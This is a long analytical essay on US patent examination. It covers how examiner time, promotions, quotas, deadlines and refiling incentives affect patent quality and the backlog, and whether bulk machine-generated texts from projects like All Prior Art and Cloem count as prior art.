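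Active ingredients are comparatively easy to examine because the office can search for chemical structures efficiently and the law has fairly clear rules on when a compound is too similar to a known one. Secondary patents, such as one on a slow-release tablet, are harder to examine. The examiner has to search a broad literature for reasons somebody would have wanted such a tablet, and then judge whether making it was obvious. If promotions do harm by taking away time, they should do more harm to secondary patents.

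To test this, Frakes and Wasserman lined up the promotions as if they had all happened on the same day and compared the patents granted before and after. They counted a patent as valid if the European Patent Office had allowed the same invention. It had done so for 92 percent of active-ingredient patents and 84 percent of secondary ones.

In the year after a promotion, the share of secondary patents that passed this test was 8.7 points lower than in the year before. When the comparison covers two years on either side, the difference is 5.3 points, because the drop was temporary. In the quarterly figures, validity held steady before the promotion, fell by more than 10 points for about six months, and returned to its old level within a year. For active-ingredient patents, the estimated change was close to zero.

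The recovery is hard to explain by time alone, because examiners never got the lost hours back. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners keep improving with experience and that each promotion sets them back. If so, an examiner with a senior's experience and a junior's hours would do better than current seniors or juniors, and more time would bring a lasting benefit. But examiners may instead learn to fit the work into the time they have. They would then adapt to having more time as well, and the gain from adding it might be small.

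The evidence leans towards lasting harm but doesn't settle the matter. After adjusting for experience, Frakes and Wasserman found that secondary patents granted at GS-14 were 10 percentage points less likely to pass the European test than those granted at GS-11. In the earlier study of all technologies, grant rates also took years to come down after promotion to GS-14.

The recovery could also be explained by examiners working less hard for a few months after a promotion. Those examiners should also be less careful with active-ingredient applications, so the lack of any change there is evidence against this explanation, but only weak evidence. There were only 624 active-ingredient patents, compared with 2,678 secondary ones, and the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant (p = 0.2). Careless examination would also do less damage among active-ingredient applications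 if fewer of them are bad to begin with.

In February 2010, the patent office gave every examiner two more hours per application, whatever their grade or field. Over the next two years, the share of secondary patents that passed the European test was 9.1 percentage points higher than in the two years before, while active-ingredient patents showed no such gain. Because the reform had nothing to do with promotions, neither celebration nor signing authority can explain the increase. But every examiner got the extra hours at once, so there was no comparison group, and anything else that changed around 2010 could have caused the increase.

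The size of the gain is also a reason for caution. Examiners of drug patents have about seven hours more per application at GS-11 than at GS-14, and this was associated with a difference of 10 points. It would be surprising if two hours had almost as large an effect. More time probably improved these patents, but the reform doesn't show by how much.

### Knowing that a patent is weak, and proving it

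All of this might suggest that overworked examiners cannot tell good applications from bad. Lei and Wright (2017), in *Why weak patents?*, found that they often can. Lei and Wright (2009), in *Why Weak Patents?*, an earlier version of the study, explain the test in detail. They took US patents from applications filed between 1990 and 1995 for which the applicant had also applied in Europe, and used software that compares the wording of documents to find earlier patents that looked relevant but that nobody had cited. From these they calculated the share of prior art that the examiner had missed:

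share missed = missed / (missed + cited)

Lei and Wright found that patents with a larger share of missed prior art did better in Europe, even when they compared only patents from the same examiner, field and year. If examiners searched blindly until the time ran out, those patents should have done worse. The natural explanation is that examiners searched quickly when an invention looked good and harder when they had doubts. They granted the doubtful patents anyway, and almost 35 percent of the patents in the sample failed in Europe.

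In the 2009 version, Lei and Wright blamed the rules, starting with the examiner's burden of proof. A former examiner told them how sad it felt to suspect an application was bad and not find the prior art to stop it. Applicants can also keep pursuing an application after a "final" rejection, while the examiner earns little or no credit for continuing to argue. Lei and Wright concluded that the office could greatly reduce the number of weak patents by giving examiners more power to refuse applications, even without giving them more time. In the abstract of the 2017 version, they are more cautious and leave open why the office makes such poor use of what its examiners know.

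This is consistent with Frakes and Wasserman's finding that the same examiners rejected more applications when they had more time. An examiner who spots a weak application in the first hour still needs many more hours to prove it is weak. But the rules limit what extra time can achieve, because an applicant who is willing to keep paying can outlast even a well-founded rejection.

### Whether more time is worth the money

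Even if more time would prevent bad patents, it might cost more than it saves. *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (Lemley, 2001) makes the classic case against paying for it. Ignorance is rational when finding something out would cost more than the answer is worth. By Lemley's estimate, owners sue over at most 2 percent of patents, and fewer than 0.2 percent reach trial. Nearly two-thirds lapse early because their owners stop paying the fees. If examiners studied every application carefully, they would therefore spend most of the extra time on patents that never matter, whereas lawyers and experts can devote hundreds or thousands of hours to the few that do.

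Lemley estimated the effect of giving examiners 36 hours per application instead of 18. He assumed that the cost of pursuing an original application would rise from $20,000 to $30,000 because the office would charge higher fees and applicants' lawyers would answer more objections. Even with 10 percent fewer applications, total application costs would grow by $1.52 billion a year. Litigation and licensing cost $2.62 billion a year, so issuing 10 percent fewer patents would save $262 million.

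In *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, Frakes and Wasserman (2019) redid the calculation, replacing several of Lemley's guesses with estimates, and reached the opposite conclusion. The table shows both calculations, with Frakes and Wasserman's own figures for theirs.

| Effect of doubling examination time | Lemley | Frakes and Wasserman |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer patents | 10% (assumed) | 27% |
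| Less litigation | 10% (assumed) | 44% |
| Yearly cost | $1.52 billion, including applicants' legal fees | $660 million, for examiners only |
| Yearly saving | $262 million | $904 million |

Frakes and Wasserman's estimated saving has three parts. Fewer lawsuits would save $491 million, and fewer challenges before the patent office's own trial board would save $112 million. Applicants would save the remaining $301 million in legal fees, because better examination would spare each application, by their estimate, about half a round of argument with the examiner.

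The dispute is largely about those fees. Lemley expected a more thorough examiner to make more work for applicants' lawyers, while Frakes and Wasserman expect less. Without the $301 million saved in fees, their total saving would be $603 million, less than the $660 million cost. Replacing Lemley's 10 percent with their 44 percent raises his saving to about $1.15 billion, still less than his cost of $1.52 billion.

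That item rests on some of their weakest evidence. Applications took 0.56 more rounds at GS-14 than at GS-7, but almost four-fifths of that increase occurred by GS-11. Promotions up to that grade come so quickly that the effects of learning are hard to separate from the effects of having less time.

Both calculations leave out much of the harm that bad patents do. Frakes and Wasserman don't estimate the harm from higher prices, blocked competitors or inventions that nobody pursues for fear of a lawsuit. Lemley did consider some of these. He thought few companies avoid a field because of patents they have never read, and he put the cost of paying off owners of bad patents at no more than $443 million a year. But that figure assumes that more time would stop only 10 percent of patents. At 27 percent it would be about $1.2 billion, and adding the larger saving on litigation would bring the total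 above his cost estimate of $1.52 billion. His conclusion holds when he relaxes his assumptions one at a time, but not when several change together.

Lemley's case also depends on courts catching the bad patents that matter. In the lawsuits he cites, the final ruling on validity came an average of 8.6 years after the grant. IPBiz's *Further criticism of Lemley's "rational ignorance" at the USPTO* (2004) quotes Joseph Farrell and Robert Merges, who argue that challengers often have much less incentive to fight than patent owners do. A company that defeats a patent in court pays for the case alone, but its competitors benefit too.

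The case for paying for more examination time is strongest where mistakes are expensive. In the drug study, Frakes and Wasserman estimate that 50 percent more time for secondary drug patents would cost about $20 million a year and save $44 million in litigation. They also estimate that each year of such examination would bring generic drugs to market a combined 18.5 years earlier, for instance one year earlier for each of 18 or 19 drugs. The estimate assumes that the gain in validity would last, but the quick recovery after promotions puts that in doubt.

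Examiners would also have to use the extra time well. *What Litigators Can Teach the Patent Office About Pharmaceutical Patents* (2022) cites cut-and-paste rejections as a reason to doubt that more hours alone would make examiners more thorough. The patent-law blog Written Description (2014) raised the possibility of replacing standards that take long to apply with clearer rules, which would reduce the work per application instead of adding capacity. The results for active ingredients, which already have clear rules and good search tools, give this idea some support.

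Doubling the time for every application would take about 7.7 million more hours a year. At 1,600 examining hours per person, the patent office would need about 4,800 more examiners, roughly fourteen times as many as it added in the nine years to 2024. The reviewer for Jotwell asks whether the office could find enough people of similar quality, and whether the $660 million estimate is too low, given that the office already budgets nearly $3 billion a year for patents. If the office doubled the time per application without hiring anyone, it would decide about 215,000 fewer applications a year, which would be added to the backlog.

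## Backlogs, quotas and deadlines

Giving examiners more time per application lengthens the backlog, so a patent office that is already behind tends to give them less. Its managers can require each examiner to decide more applications, and they can set deadlines, which examiners may meet by rushing at the last moment. The US office can also shorten its queue by granting doubtful patents, because applicants it refuses can file again.

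### Higher quotas

The US patent office sets examiners a quota of work for every two-week period. Raising the quota cuts the hours available per application, and examiners who get fewer hours grant more patents, even if nobody tells them to lower their standards. GAO (2025) held focus groups with nearly 50 examiners from a staff of about 9,000. This small group said they put the number of applications they review ahead of quality, which is what the quota rewards.

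Shu, Tian and Zhan (2022) studied workload directly instead of relying on promotions, and found that busier examiners granted lower-quality patents. Their result is less open to the objection that promoted examiners also have less supervision, although busy examiners may differ from the rest in other ways.

### The last day of the quota period

*Procrastination in the Workplace* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2016) found that examiners completed nearly half of their first reports immediately before a deadline. An examiner who has put off several reviews until then cannot do them all properly. Rejecting an application normally takes more work than granting it, so the rush might produce a burst of hasty grants.

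Patent examiners facing deadlines issued hasty rejections rather than hasty grants. A grant ends the examination, so the examiner cannot correct it later, but after a poorly reasoned rejection the applicant replies and the examiner can do the proper evaluation in the next round. Frakes and Wasserman (2024), in *Deadlines Versus Continuous Incentives*, call these "shotgun" rejections. Before a reform in 2011, examiners allowed applications in the first round less often when they finished them on the last day, and the difference was roughly 60 to 100 percent of the average rate.

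Examiners generally reached accurate decisions in later rounds, so the main harm was delay. But each wasted round also took hours that examiners could have spent on another application. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that procrastination may account for nearly a sixth of the backlog's yearly growth.

Procrastination could explain the bunching, but so could examiners saving the closest calls for the end of the period and rejecting them to gain another round of thinking time. The bunching increased immediately when examiners began working from home, which is easier to explain by procrastination than by a change in how they sort their cases.

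A shortage of time produces extra grants after a promotion but extra rejections before a deadline. A promoted examiner has fewer hours for the whole application and will not regain them in a later round. An examiner facing a deadline is short of time only until the period ends, and can reject the application now and consider it further later. The kind of error therefore depends partly on which decision the reviewer can still correct.

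A hasty rejection does lasting harm if the applicant gives up. Harutyunyan, Chervenak and colleagues (2024) argue in *Patent Quality in the United States* that rejecting good applications is more widespread than granting bad ones. If they are right, an office that guards only against bad patents is neglecting the more common mistake.

In 2011 the patent office kept the two-week quota but added bonuses based on how many days examiners took on average. Promptly, the share of first reviews that examiners finished on the last day fell by about half. The difference between last-day decisions and others almost disappeared.

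Constant time pressure might have made every review slightly worse. To check, Frakes and Wasserman compared GS-14 examiners, who sign their own decisions, with junior examiners, who have less control over timing because a supervisor must sign first. The new bonuses should have affected GS-14 examiners more. Their applications moved faster relative to those of junior examiners, and their decisions agreed with the European Patent Office's as often as before. This comparison would miss any harm that affected both groups equally. Still, it suggests that an office can reduce some delay by changing when examiners work, without cutting the hours they spend on each application.

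Deadlines may be more dangerous when the hurried decision is an approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has target dates for its reviews of new drugs. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) reported in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* that drugs approved in the two months before their deadlines later had more safety problems, including withdrawals from the market, than drugs approved at other times. The FDA disputed their data and they published a correction, so the study does not reliably show how large any effect is. The drugs with the most difficult safety questions may also take longest to review, so they would tend to be approved near the deadline and have more safety problems afterwards even if nobody had rushed.

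### Rejected applications come back

After the US patent office refuses an application, the applicant can pay for another round of examination, called a request for continued examination, or file a new application, called a continuation. Applicants can do this as many times as they like. According to Frakes and Wasserman's 2015 paper *Does the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office Grant Too Many Bad Patents?*, repeat filings grew from 11 percent of all applications in fiscal year 1980 to 40 percent in 2012.

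The effect on workload follows from simple arithmetic. Let N be the number of new applications, r the share of decisions that are rejections, and f the share of rejected applicants who file again. If r and f stay the same in every round, the total number of decisions the office must make is

N / (1 − r × f)

Suppose an office receives 8,000 new applications a year, rejects 30 percent, and half of the rejected applicants return. It has to make about 9,410 decisions. If it rejects only 20 percent, it has to make about 8,890, or about 520 fewer. In a field where 80 percent of rejected applicants return, the same change removes about 1,000 decisions. An office that wants to shorten its queue therefore gains most by being lenient in the fields where rejected applicants are most likely to return.

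Persistent applicants may also have the most valuable patents at stake. *The Duration of Patent Examination at the European Patent Office* (Harhoff and Wagner, 2009) covers 215,265 applications filed between 1982 and 1998. Applicants pushed for quick grants on their most valuable inventions, but fought longer over them when refusal was near.

Repeat applicants were a bigger problem because their fees didn't cover the cost of examining their applications. In fiscal year 2011, examining an application cost the US office about $3,600 on average, while a large company paid $1,090 in examination fees. A request for continued examination cost the office an estimated $1,696 and brought in $810. The office made up the difference with fees on patents it had already granted, which supplied more than half of its patent budget. Frakes and Wasserman found in an earlier study that the office also granted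 more patents when it was short of money, especially to large companies and in fields where owners tend to renew their patents.

A fall in income can therefore reduce review capacity just when the backlog is large. In *Written Testimony of David J. Kappos* (2026), Kappos recalls having to freeze hiring as the patent office's director after the 2009 downturn. By May 2010, the office had lost 127 examiners that fiscal year and replaced nine. In 2011, Congress let the office set its own fees, which Kappos credits with building up a reserve. But examination fees remained below cost. In 2016, examining an application cost about $4,200 and a large company paid $1,600, according to The Hamilton Project's *Decreasing the Patent Office’s Incentives to Grant Invalid Patents* (2017).

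### Did the backlog lead to more grants?

To test whether the office acted on this incentive, Frakes and Wasserman obtained data on all 4,733,263 patent applications filed from 1991 to 2010. They sorted the applications into 37 fields and ranked the fields by how common repeat filings were at the start of the period. Software, business methods, genetics and medical devices ranked high, while furniture and clothing ranked low.

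They also needed to know when the office was short of resources. For each year, they estimated the fees it could collect from granted patents and divided them by the net cost of examining the waiting applications. This ratio rose in the early 1990s, then fell by about 23 percent between 1994 and 1995 and by another 30 percent by 2000. By 2009 it had fallen almost 39 percent more. The ratio fell mainly because the backlog grew, by 14 percent in the first half of the 1990s and 114 percent in the second.

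Grant rates can change for many reasons, such as better applications or a change in the economy. Frakes and Wasserman therefore compared the change in fields with many repeat filings to the change in fields with few:

effect = change in high-refiling fields − change in low-refiling fields

If the grant rate rises from 70 to 72 percent in software and stays at 65 percent in furniture, the effect is 2 percentage points. Anything that raises both rates equally does not affect this result. The actual analysis used the whole range of refiling rates instead of two groups, so an unusual event in a single field would have had less influence.

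While resources were improving in the early 1990s, the difference between the fields barely changed. Once resources began to shrink, the office granted relatively more patents in the fields with many repeat filings, and the difference remained statistically significant throughout the decline. The office also allowed relatively more claims per patent in those fields, which gives applicants less reason to file again for the remaining claims.

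Software and genetics were changing in ways that furniture was not, which weakens this comparison. Better inventions or more permissive court rulings in those fields could also have raised their grant rates. However, grant rates in the fields had moved together before resources deteriorated, and the difference narrowed slightly in 2010 when resources began to recover, although one year of recovery is limited evidence.

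The way the office counted decisions could also distort the measured grant rate. Frakes and Wasserman calculated this rate as grants divided by applications granted or abandoned. The denominator included rejected applications followed by a continuation, but not those followed by a request for continued examination. Such requests made up 63 percent of repeat filings over the whole period and close to 75 percent from 2000 onwards. A shift towards them would raise the measured grant rate even if examiners decided as before, and would raise it most in fields with many repeat filings. Frakes and Wasserman also calculated rates that included the requests in the denominator. The increase in claims per patent is useful additional evidence because it doesn't depend on this count.

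Even if the backlog caused the extra grants, the comparison doesn't show that those patents were invalid. A well-funded office might have been rejecting too many good applications. Frakes and Wasserman's interpretation is more plausible, because an office that was only correcting excessive strictness would have no reason to do so mainly where applicants refile.

The patent office tried to limit repeat filings in 2007, but applicants challenged the rules in court and it withdrew them two years later.

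### The US backlog since 2020

The recent backlog in the United States grew over about five years. The table combines figures from the patent office and GAO.

| Date | Applications waiting for a first decision |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 576,103 |
| January 2025 | 837,928 |
| September 2025 | about 788,000 |
| April 6, 2026 | 776,995 |
| August 2026 | about 756,000 |
| Office's goal, with no date set | under 599,000 |

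The office announced the goal in September 2025. To reach it, the office has required examiners to review more applications, has cut their training and has expanded its use of AI search tools, according to GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, published on November 5, 2026. USPTO (2026) announced in April that examiners were issuing more first office actions in a fiscal year than the office was receiving new applications, for the first time in nearly a decade.

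The backlog is falling, but more slowly than the office planned. Squires gave Congress a target of 688,000 by September 30, the end of fiscal year 2026. In August the backlog was still about 68,000 above that target.

Progress has also slowed. The backlog fell by about 50,000 in the eight months to September 2025, but by only 32,000 in the next eleven. Part of the difference is seasonal, because the office gets most done in the second half of its fiscal year. The eleven-month figure is a better guide because it covers nearly a full year. At that pace, the remaining 157,000 would take about four and a half years, until early 2031. Based on its own analysis, GAO also considers the office unlikely to reach the goal before 2031, even with examiners doing more work, unless fewer of them leave.

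Examiner attrition rose from 2.9 percent in fiscal year 2020 to 7.6 percent in 2025, and was still 7.6 percent over the twelve months to August 2026. In an office of about 8,900 examiners, the increase means roughly 420 more departures a year. Under the allotments that Frakes and Wasserman studied, a GS-7 examiner got about twice as many hours per application as a GS-14, so replacing one senior examiner's output took about two beginners, even before allowing for training.

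Higher quotas could therefore reduce the office's capacity by driving experienced examiners away, and the office would then have to ask still more of those who remain. The examiners' union and former officials told GAO that the current measures may be unsustainable and could keep attrition high. The union has an interest in lower quotas, and interviews cannot separate the effect of quotas from other reasons for leaving a federal job. The year 2020 may also be an unusually low starting point. The 632 examiners who left in 2022 were already between 7 and 8 percent of the staff, if the counts are comparable.

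### Why waits grew while the backlog shrank

GAO found that the average wait for a final decision rose by 11 percent between January 2025 and August 2026, although the backlog had fallen by about 10 percent. Part of the explanation is how USPTO measures waits. Its *Patents data at a glance* bases the average wait for a first office action on applications that received one in the past three months. When examiners clear the oldest applications, the average rises, even if somebody filing today will wait less. Squires told Congress in March that the increase was expected. By September, Kappos reported that the wait for a first action had begun to improve.

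The other, less reassuring explanation is that examiners moved hours from later rounds to first office actions. An application leaves the backlog as soon as an examiner sends a first action, even if a final decision is far off, so this shift would reduce the backlog while work accumulated in the later rounds.

Some of this may already be happening. Law360's *USPTO Is Seeing A Rise In Continued Examination Requests* reported in September 2026 that requests for continued examination had risen sharply, and linked the increase partly to the effort to cut the backlog of new applications. An application with such a request doesn't return to the published backlog. The USPTO's traditional figure for the total wait also excludes these applications, though it publishes another that includes them. The best measure of whether the office is catching up is its total inventory, which counts every pending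 application at any stage.

The office also misses many of its time limits. In fiscal year 2025, it mailed 74 percent of its letters in time to avoid having to extend a patent's term, short of its target of 80 percent (USPTO, 2026).

### What the quality figures can show

In April the patent office said it had reduced the backlog while exceeding all its targets for "patent quality statutory compliance", which is a measure of whether examiners' decisions meet particular legal requirements, such as novelty and non-obviousness. This measure would help reveal a sudden rise in obvious mistakes.

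An office can meet every one of these targets and still grant many invalid patents. Suppose 96 percent of patents meet each of the four main requirements, and failures on one are unrelated to failures on the others. The share that meets all four is then

0.96 × 0.96 × 0.96 × 0.96 ≈ 0.85

About 15 percent of patents would fail at least one requirement, close to the one in six implied by the US Patent and Trademark Office's own figures for 2023. IPWatchdog's *GAO Says USPTO Falls Short on Oversight, Patent Quality Efforts* (2025) reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) criticised the patent office for having no overall goal for compliance with all the requirements together. GAO also found that supervisors select examiners' work for review in a way that produces a biased sample, so the reviews are a poor guide to an examiner's usual standard.

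Even a larger or better sample could still miss patents that should not have been granted. A second reviewer can spot a badly argued rejection by reading it, but can discover that an invention is old only by finding the earlier document. If both the examiner and the reviewer miss that document, the patent counts as compliant, so weak checks can keep the measured error rate low.

Court rulings will also come too late to serve as an early warning. If final rulings come 8.6 years after a patent is granted, the average in the lawsuits Lemley cited, those on patents granted in 2026 will arrive around 2035. European Patent Office decisions on the same inventions could provide earlier evidence, especially if researchers compare examiners whose quotas rose by different amounts.

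## Machine-written prior art published in bulk

AI can add to a patent examiner's workload by producing more applications, which raises the volume V, and more publications, which raises the per-item load L because the examiner has more to search.

Patent applicants pay a fee for each application, which helps fund the examiner's work. A text posted online costs its publisher almost nothing and can turn up in the search for every later application in its field. If a useless text appears in 200 searches and examiners take two minutes to read it each time, they spend nearly seven hours on it.

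Companies have long published inventions to stop rivals from patenting them. The journal Research Disclosure has printed such descriptions since 1960, and IBM and Xerox ran their own journals. Yordy (2021) reports in *The Library of Babel for Prior Art* that granted patents have cited publications of this kind more than 50,000 times. People had worked out the ideas in those publications, but since the 2010s several projects have used software to publish descriptions of inventions that nobody has thought of.

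### How the projects make their text

Cloem, a French company, uses software to generate variants of a client's patent claims. The software replaces terms with narrower ones, with the names of parts or with opposites, and adds or deletes phrases. A claim to a vehicle with a fastener might become a claim to a bicycle with a screw. One set of claims can yield tens of thousands of variants, as Hattenbach and Glucoft (2015) explain in *Patents in an Era of Infinite Monkeys and Artificial Intelligence*. A client can publish the variants to stop competitors from patenting improvements on the client's invention or on their own inventions.

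The artist and roboticist Alexander Reben launched All Prior Art and a companion project, All the Claims, in 2016 to obstruct companies that buy patents mainly to sue. His program takes language from US patents and published applications, recombines it into new paragraphs and posts them online. Reben told the radio network NPR that it could produce about 36,000 a minute (*Can Silly Patents Help Fight Frivolous Lawsuits?*, 2016). By March 2022 All Prior Art had published more than 570 million texts, according to *Procedurally Generated Prior Art* (Schneider, 2022), which the program could have written in about 11 days at that rate.

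That total is somewhat uncertain. The anonymous essay *107,000 AI-Generated Paragraphs Are Trying to Kill Patent Trolls* (2026) gives a far lower figure in its title. But Boing Boing had already reported 1.66 million texts in April 2016, so the lower figure is probably wrong or counts something else.

Reben acknowledges in his description of All Prior Art that most of the output is nonsense. In one text, each sentence is grammatical, but together they don't describe anything a person could build. The text begins with a wearable device that has a battery in its strap, moves on to a computer memory and a substance for controlling pests in soil, and ends with instructions for crimping the edges of a battery case.

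Computer scientists at the University of Konstanz tried to generate more convincing abstracts, the short summaries at the front of patents. Their program takes a real abstract and replaces its nouns and verbs with words that are about equally common in other patents from the same category. It then corrects the grammar and records the date on the Bitcoin blockchain, so nobody can later dispute when the text existed. In *Automated Generation of Timestamped Patent Abstracts at Scale to Outsmart Patent-Trolls*, Hamborg, Elmaghraby and colleagues (2017) describe asking ten computer science students to rate abstracts from 1 to 6, without telling them software had written some.

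| Source of the abstracts | Average rating |
|---|---|
| All Prior Art | 2.62 |
| Konstanz program | 2.78 |
| Real patents | 3.34 |

Swapping words more carefully closed about a fifth of the gap between All Prior Art and real patents. Real patents stood out most for readability, scoring 4.35, compared with 3.07 for All Prior Art and 2.93 for the Konstanz program. The test included only three abstracts from each source and no patent examiners among the raters, so it provides little evidence about whether the machine-written abstracts would fool a professional.

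A later proposal, All the Patents' *Defensive Prior Art Through Exhaustive Claim Combination*, would use a language model to turn every existing patent claim into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that claims with similar meanings get similar numbers. Software would then group the claims by similarity and publish every possible combination.

Publishing every combination is impossible in practice. Ten million claims would give about 50 trillion pairs, and publishing the pairs alone would take more than 2,600 years at All Prior Art's speed. Any real version would have to choose which combinations to publish, and choosing well requires some judgment about which ones make sense.

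### Little sign of use

All Prior Art had two visitors from the US patent office in its first three days, according to data Reben gave NPR. He said that once a text was online, "the onus is on the patent office" to find it. Daniel Nazer of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, doubted that examiners would, because they tend to search narrow sources such as technical journals. The office's spokesman did not say whether examiners would use the site, but pointed to a programme that lets outsiders send in publications, which leaves them to find each document and explain why it is relevant.

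Three patent attorneys interviewed for IP CloseUp's *“All Prior Art” algorithm won’t stop bad patents or actors* (2016) also expected the project to fail. Schneider found that no federal court opinion on prior art had cited All Prior Art or All the Claims by March 2022. According to the anonymous 2026 essay, no US court has yet ruled on whether AI-generated text counts as prior art.

There is also no known case since 2022 of an examiner or tribunal relying on text from these projects. Such a case could have gone unnoticed, because most examiners' decisions never reach a court and a citation to an obscure website is easy to overlook. By contrast, examiners used Research Disclosure and IBM's journal because engineers had written them and searchers knew where to look.

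### When machine-written text counts

US law bars a patent on anything already described in a patent or "printed publication", openly used or sold, or "otherwise available to the public". The statute doesn't require a publication to have a human author, so Schneider, a patent litigator, sees no reason why All Prior Art's texts would not qualify. But courts have added further requirements.

A published document counts as prior art only if people interested in the subject could find it with reasonable diligence. In *Blue Calypso v. Groupon* (2016), Groupon tried to invalidate several patents with a report that a graduate student had posted on a university web page. The Federal Circuit rejected the report as prior art because Groupon had not shown that any search-engine query would have turned it up, or that people in the field knew the page as a prominent place to discuss the technology. In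 an earlier case, the same court had accepted an article that no search engine had indexed, because it appeared on a website that specialists in computer risks knew well.

Specialists do not consult the site All Prior Art. Its texts appear in no useful order, so a piston, a display and a method of cleaning diesel exhaust can follow one another. Keyword searches can find them, and Yordy cites one case in which keyword searching was enough, but in another the court rejected student theses as prior art because a library had catalogued them only by author and title. Yordy concludes that a court would probably not count the texts that existed in 2021 as prior art, since searchers would have to get through too much nonsense to find anything useful.

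A publication must also be enabling, meaning that a skilled person could make the invention from it without undue experimentation. A patent applicant must do more, by also explaining how to use the invention and covering everything the patent claims. A text that describes how to make a chemical with no known use could not earn a patent, but it could stop somebody else from patenting the chemical after finding a use for it. Skilled readers may also fill gaps from their own knowledge, which is easier in mechanics than in biology. Cloem's software works best on mechanical inventions and software.

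Most of Cloem's and Reben's texts would fail this requirement if anybody checked them, but examiners are allowed to presume that a publication is enabling. On the patent-law blog Patently-O, Dennis Crouch (2024) traces how this presumption grew. Courts first applied it to the inventions claimed in issued patents, which an examiner had already checked, and then to everything else those patents describe. In *In re Antor Media* (2012), the Federal Circuit extended it to all publications, including those nobody has checked.

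Crouch gives the example of a conference paper that sketches a gearbox but leaves out the gear ratios and materials. An examiner can use the paper to reject an application without asking whether an engineer could build the gearbox. The applicant then has to prove that a skilled engineer could not, which is hard because it means proving a negative. Presuming that the gearbox could be built saves the examiner time at first, but the examiner spends some of that time later reading the rebuttal when the applicant's lawyers send one. If machine-written texts get the same presumption, their publishers can impose this burden of proof on applicants without explaining how to build anything.

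Even an enabling text defeats an invention's novelty only if it contains every element of a claim, arranged in the same way. Random recombination will seldom produce such a text, but it has a better chance against broad claims, because a single example covered by the claim is enough to defeat it. For example, a claim to any beverage container with a certain lid fails if an earlier text describes a mug with that lid.

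When a machine-written disclosure does succeed as prior art, it removes the hardest part of the examiner's job, which is finding a reason to combine earlier references. In Hans Oetiker's case, the rejection failed for lack of a reason to combine a hose clamp with a garment hook. If a machine-written enabling description of that combination had already been published, the examiner would not have needed that reason.

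A text that falls short of a full match can still supply one piece of an obviousness rejection. Yordy uses a simple model to argue that this will make patents harder to get. If *p* is what the public knows and *i* is what the inventor knows, the inventor gets a patent only if

i ≥ p + Δ

where Δ is the minimum advance that the law requires. Millions of machine-written texts would raise *p*, Yordy argues, even if each added only a trifle. But a paragraph that jumps from a watch strap to soil treatment teaches nothing, and a million such paragraphs teach nothing either. The argument is much stronger for texts that make sense.

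### Proposals to change the rules

Hattenbach and Glucoft would let courts decide case by case whether machine-written texts count as prior art, mainly according to the quality of the output. A small set of sensible variations on a claim would count, but if software published millions of texts and nearly all were useless, none of them would. They base this on an existing rule that a document counts against an invention only if it comes from the same field or an inventor would have had reason to consult it. They argue that nobody has reason to consult a collection that is almost entirely rubbish, and that publishing masses of nonsense leaves the public worse off because it buries useful information.

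This approach would give publishers a reason to improve their software, but it would make the status of a text depend on the rest of the collection. The same paragraph could count as prior art in a collection of a hundred but not in a collection of a million. An examiner who found a relevant paragraph would have to assess the whole collection before using it, and two examiners might disagree. Crouch notes that current law is more binary, in that a text either counts as prior art or does not.

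Yordy would instead require conception, so a text would count as prior art only if somebody had recognised and appreciated the invention. Patents and journal articles would pass automatically. A machine-written text would need further evidence, such as a person's written analysis or a computer simulation in which the AI tested the idea. Yordy would also end the presumption of enablement, so anyone relying on a publication would have to show that the invention it described worked.

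Yordy admits that both changes would add to the examiner's work. The AI's owner might hold the evidence of conception, where an examiner cannot obtain it. Ending the presumption would create work for every document an examiner cites, including those written by people. If an examiner cited four documents and needed 30 minutes to show that each was enabling, this would take two of the 19 hours available for an average application. Yordy suggests keeping the presumption for issued patents, which would reduce the extra work. The rule would also treat any text that nobody can trace to a person as AI-generated, so it could exclude useful work by anonymous human authors.

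In *Ten Thousand AI Systems Typing on Keyboards*, Villasenor (2024) reaches a similar result without asking for a new requirement. He argues that a huge database of invention descriptions is not a printed publication if no person understood what it contained. Indexing by a search engine is little help if nobody would know what to search for. A forum is prominent because people publish serious work there, unlike in a database of nonsense. More fundamentally, he argues, patent law judges inventions by what a skilled *person* would know, and people cannot know something that no human has understood.

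Villasenor also notes that publishers could post a list of queries that find each text. The court in *Blue Calypso* referred to "any combination of search words", which might mean that even an absurdly specific query is enough. Better search tools could make today's unfindable text easy to find, and he leaves open whether its legal status would then change.

His appeal to human understanding faces a harder objection. US courts have counted a thesis as prior art because a library had catalogued and shelved it, without asking whether anyone had read it. The thesis's author understood it, but an unread thesis informs a later inventor no more than an unread machine-written text does. Granting someone a 20-year right over what anybody could already have looked up is also odd, if the text is clear and easy to find. *Attention Is All You Need*, from Solve Intelligence, which sells AI tools for patent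 work, proposes counting any publication that has received enough human attention. That would treat human and machine authors alike, but it would also exclude the unread thesis.

In its April *Request for Comments Regarding the Impact of the Proliferation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the patent office asked the public whether AI-generated disclosures count as prior art, whether they should be presumed enabling and how examiners should cope with their volume. In July the office announced a public listening session on the same questions.

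No rule or guidance on machine-written prior art appears to have followed. The office issued *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* in November 2025, but this concerns who can be named as an inventor on an application. Guidance on prior art would settle only part of the matter anyway. IPWatchdog's *The USPTO’s AI Agenda* (2026) points out that the inventorship guidance binds examiners but not the courts.

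### What machine text does to a search

Suppose an examiner has time to read 50 search results. If half of them are useless machine-written text, the examiner reads only 25 useful ones. With a share *m* of machine text, the number of useful results falls to

50 × (1 − m)

If the document that would defeat the application is equally likely to be any of the 50 useful results the examiner would otherwise have read, the examiner is now half as likely to find it. Because applications are granted by default, examiners will wrongly accept more of them.

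The loss would be smaller if the search tool put the best documents first. The loss also depends on how quickly the examiner can recognise a useless text. The table uses invented figures to show how long it takes to get through 50 useful results at two minutes each.

| Share of results that are machine text | Examiner discards each in 10 seconds | Examiner must read each for 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|
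| None | 100 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Half | 108 minutes | 200 minutes |
| 90% | 175 minutes | 1,000 minutes |

Obvious nonsense is a nuisance, but plausible text could take up nearly the whole examination. Spending a thousand minutes on it would use almost 17 of the 19 hours that an examination takes on average.

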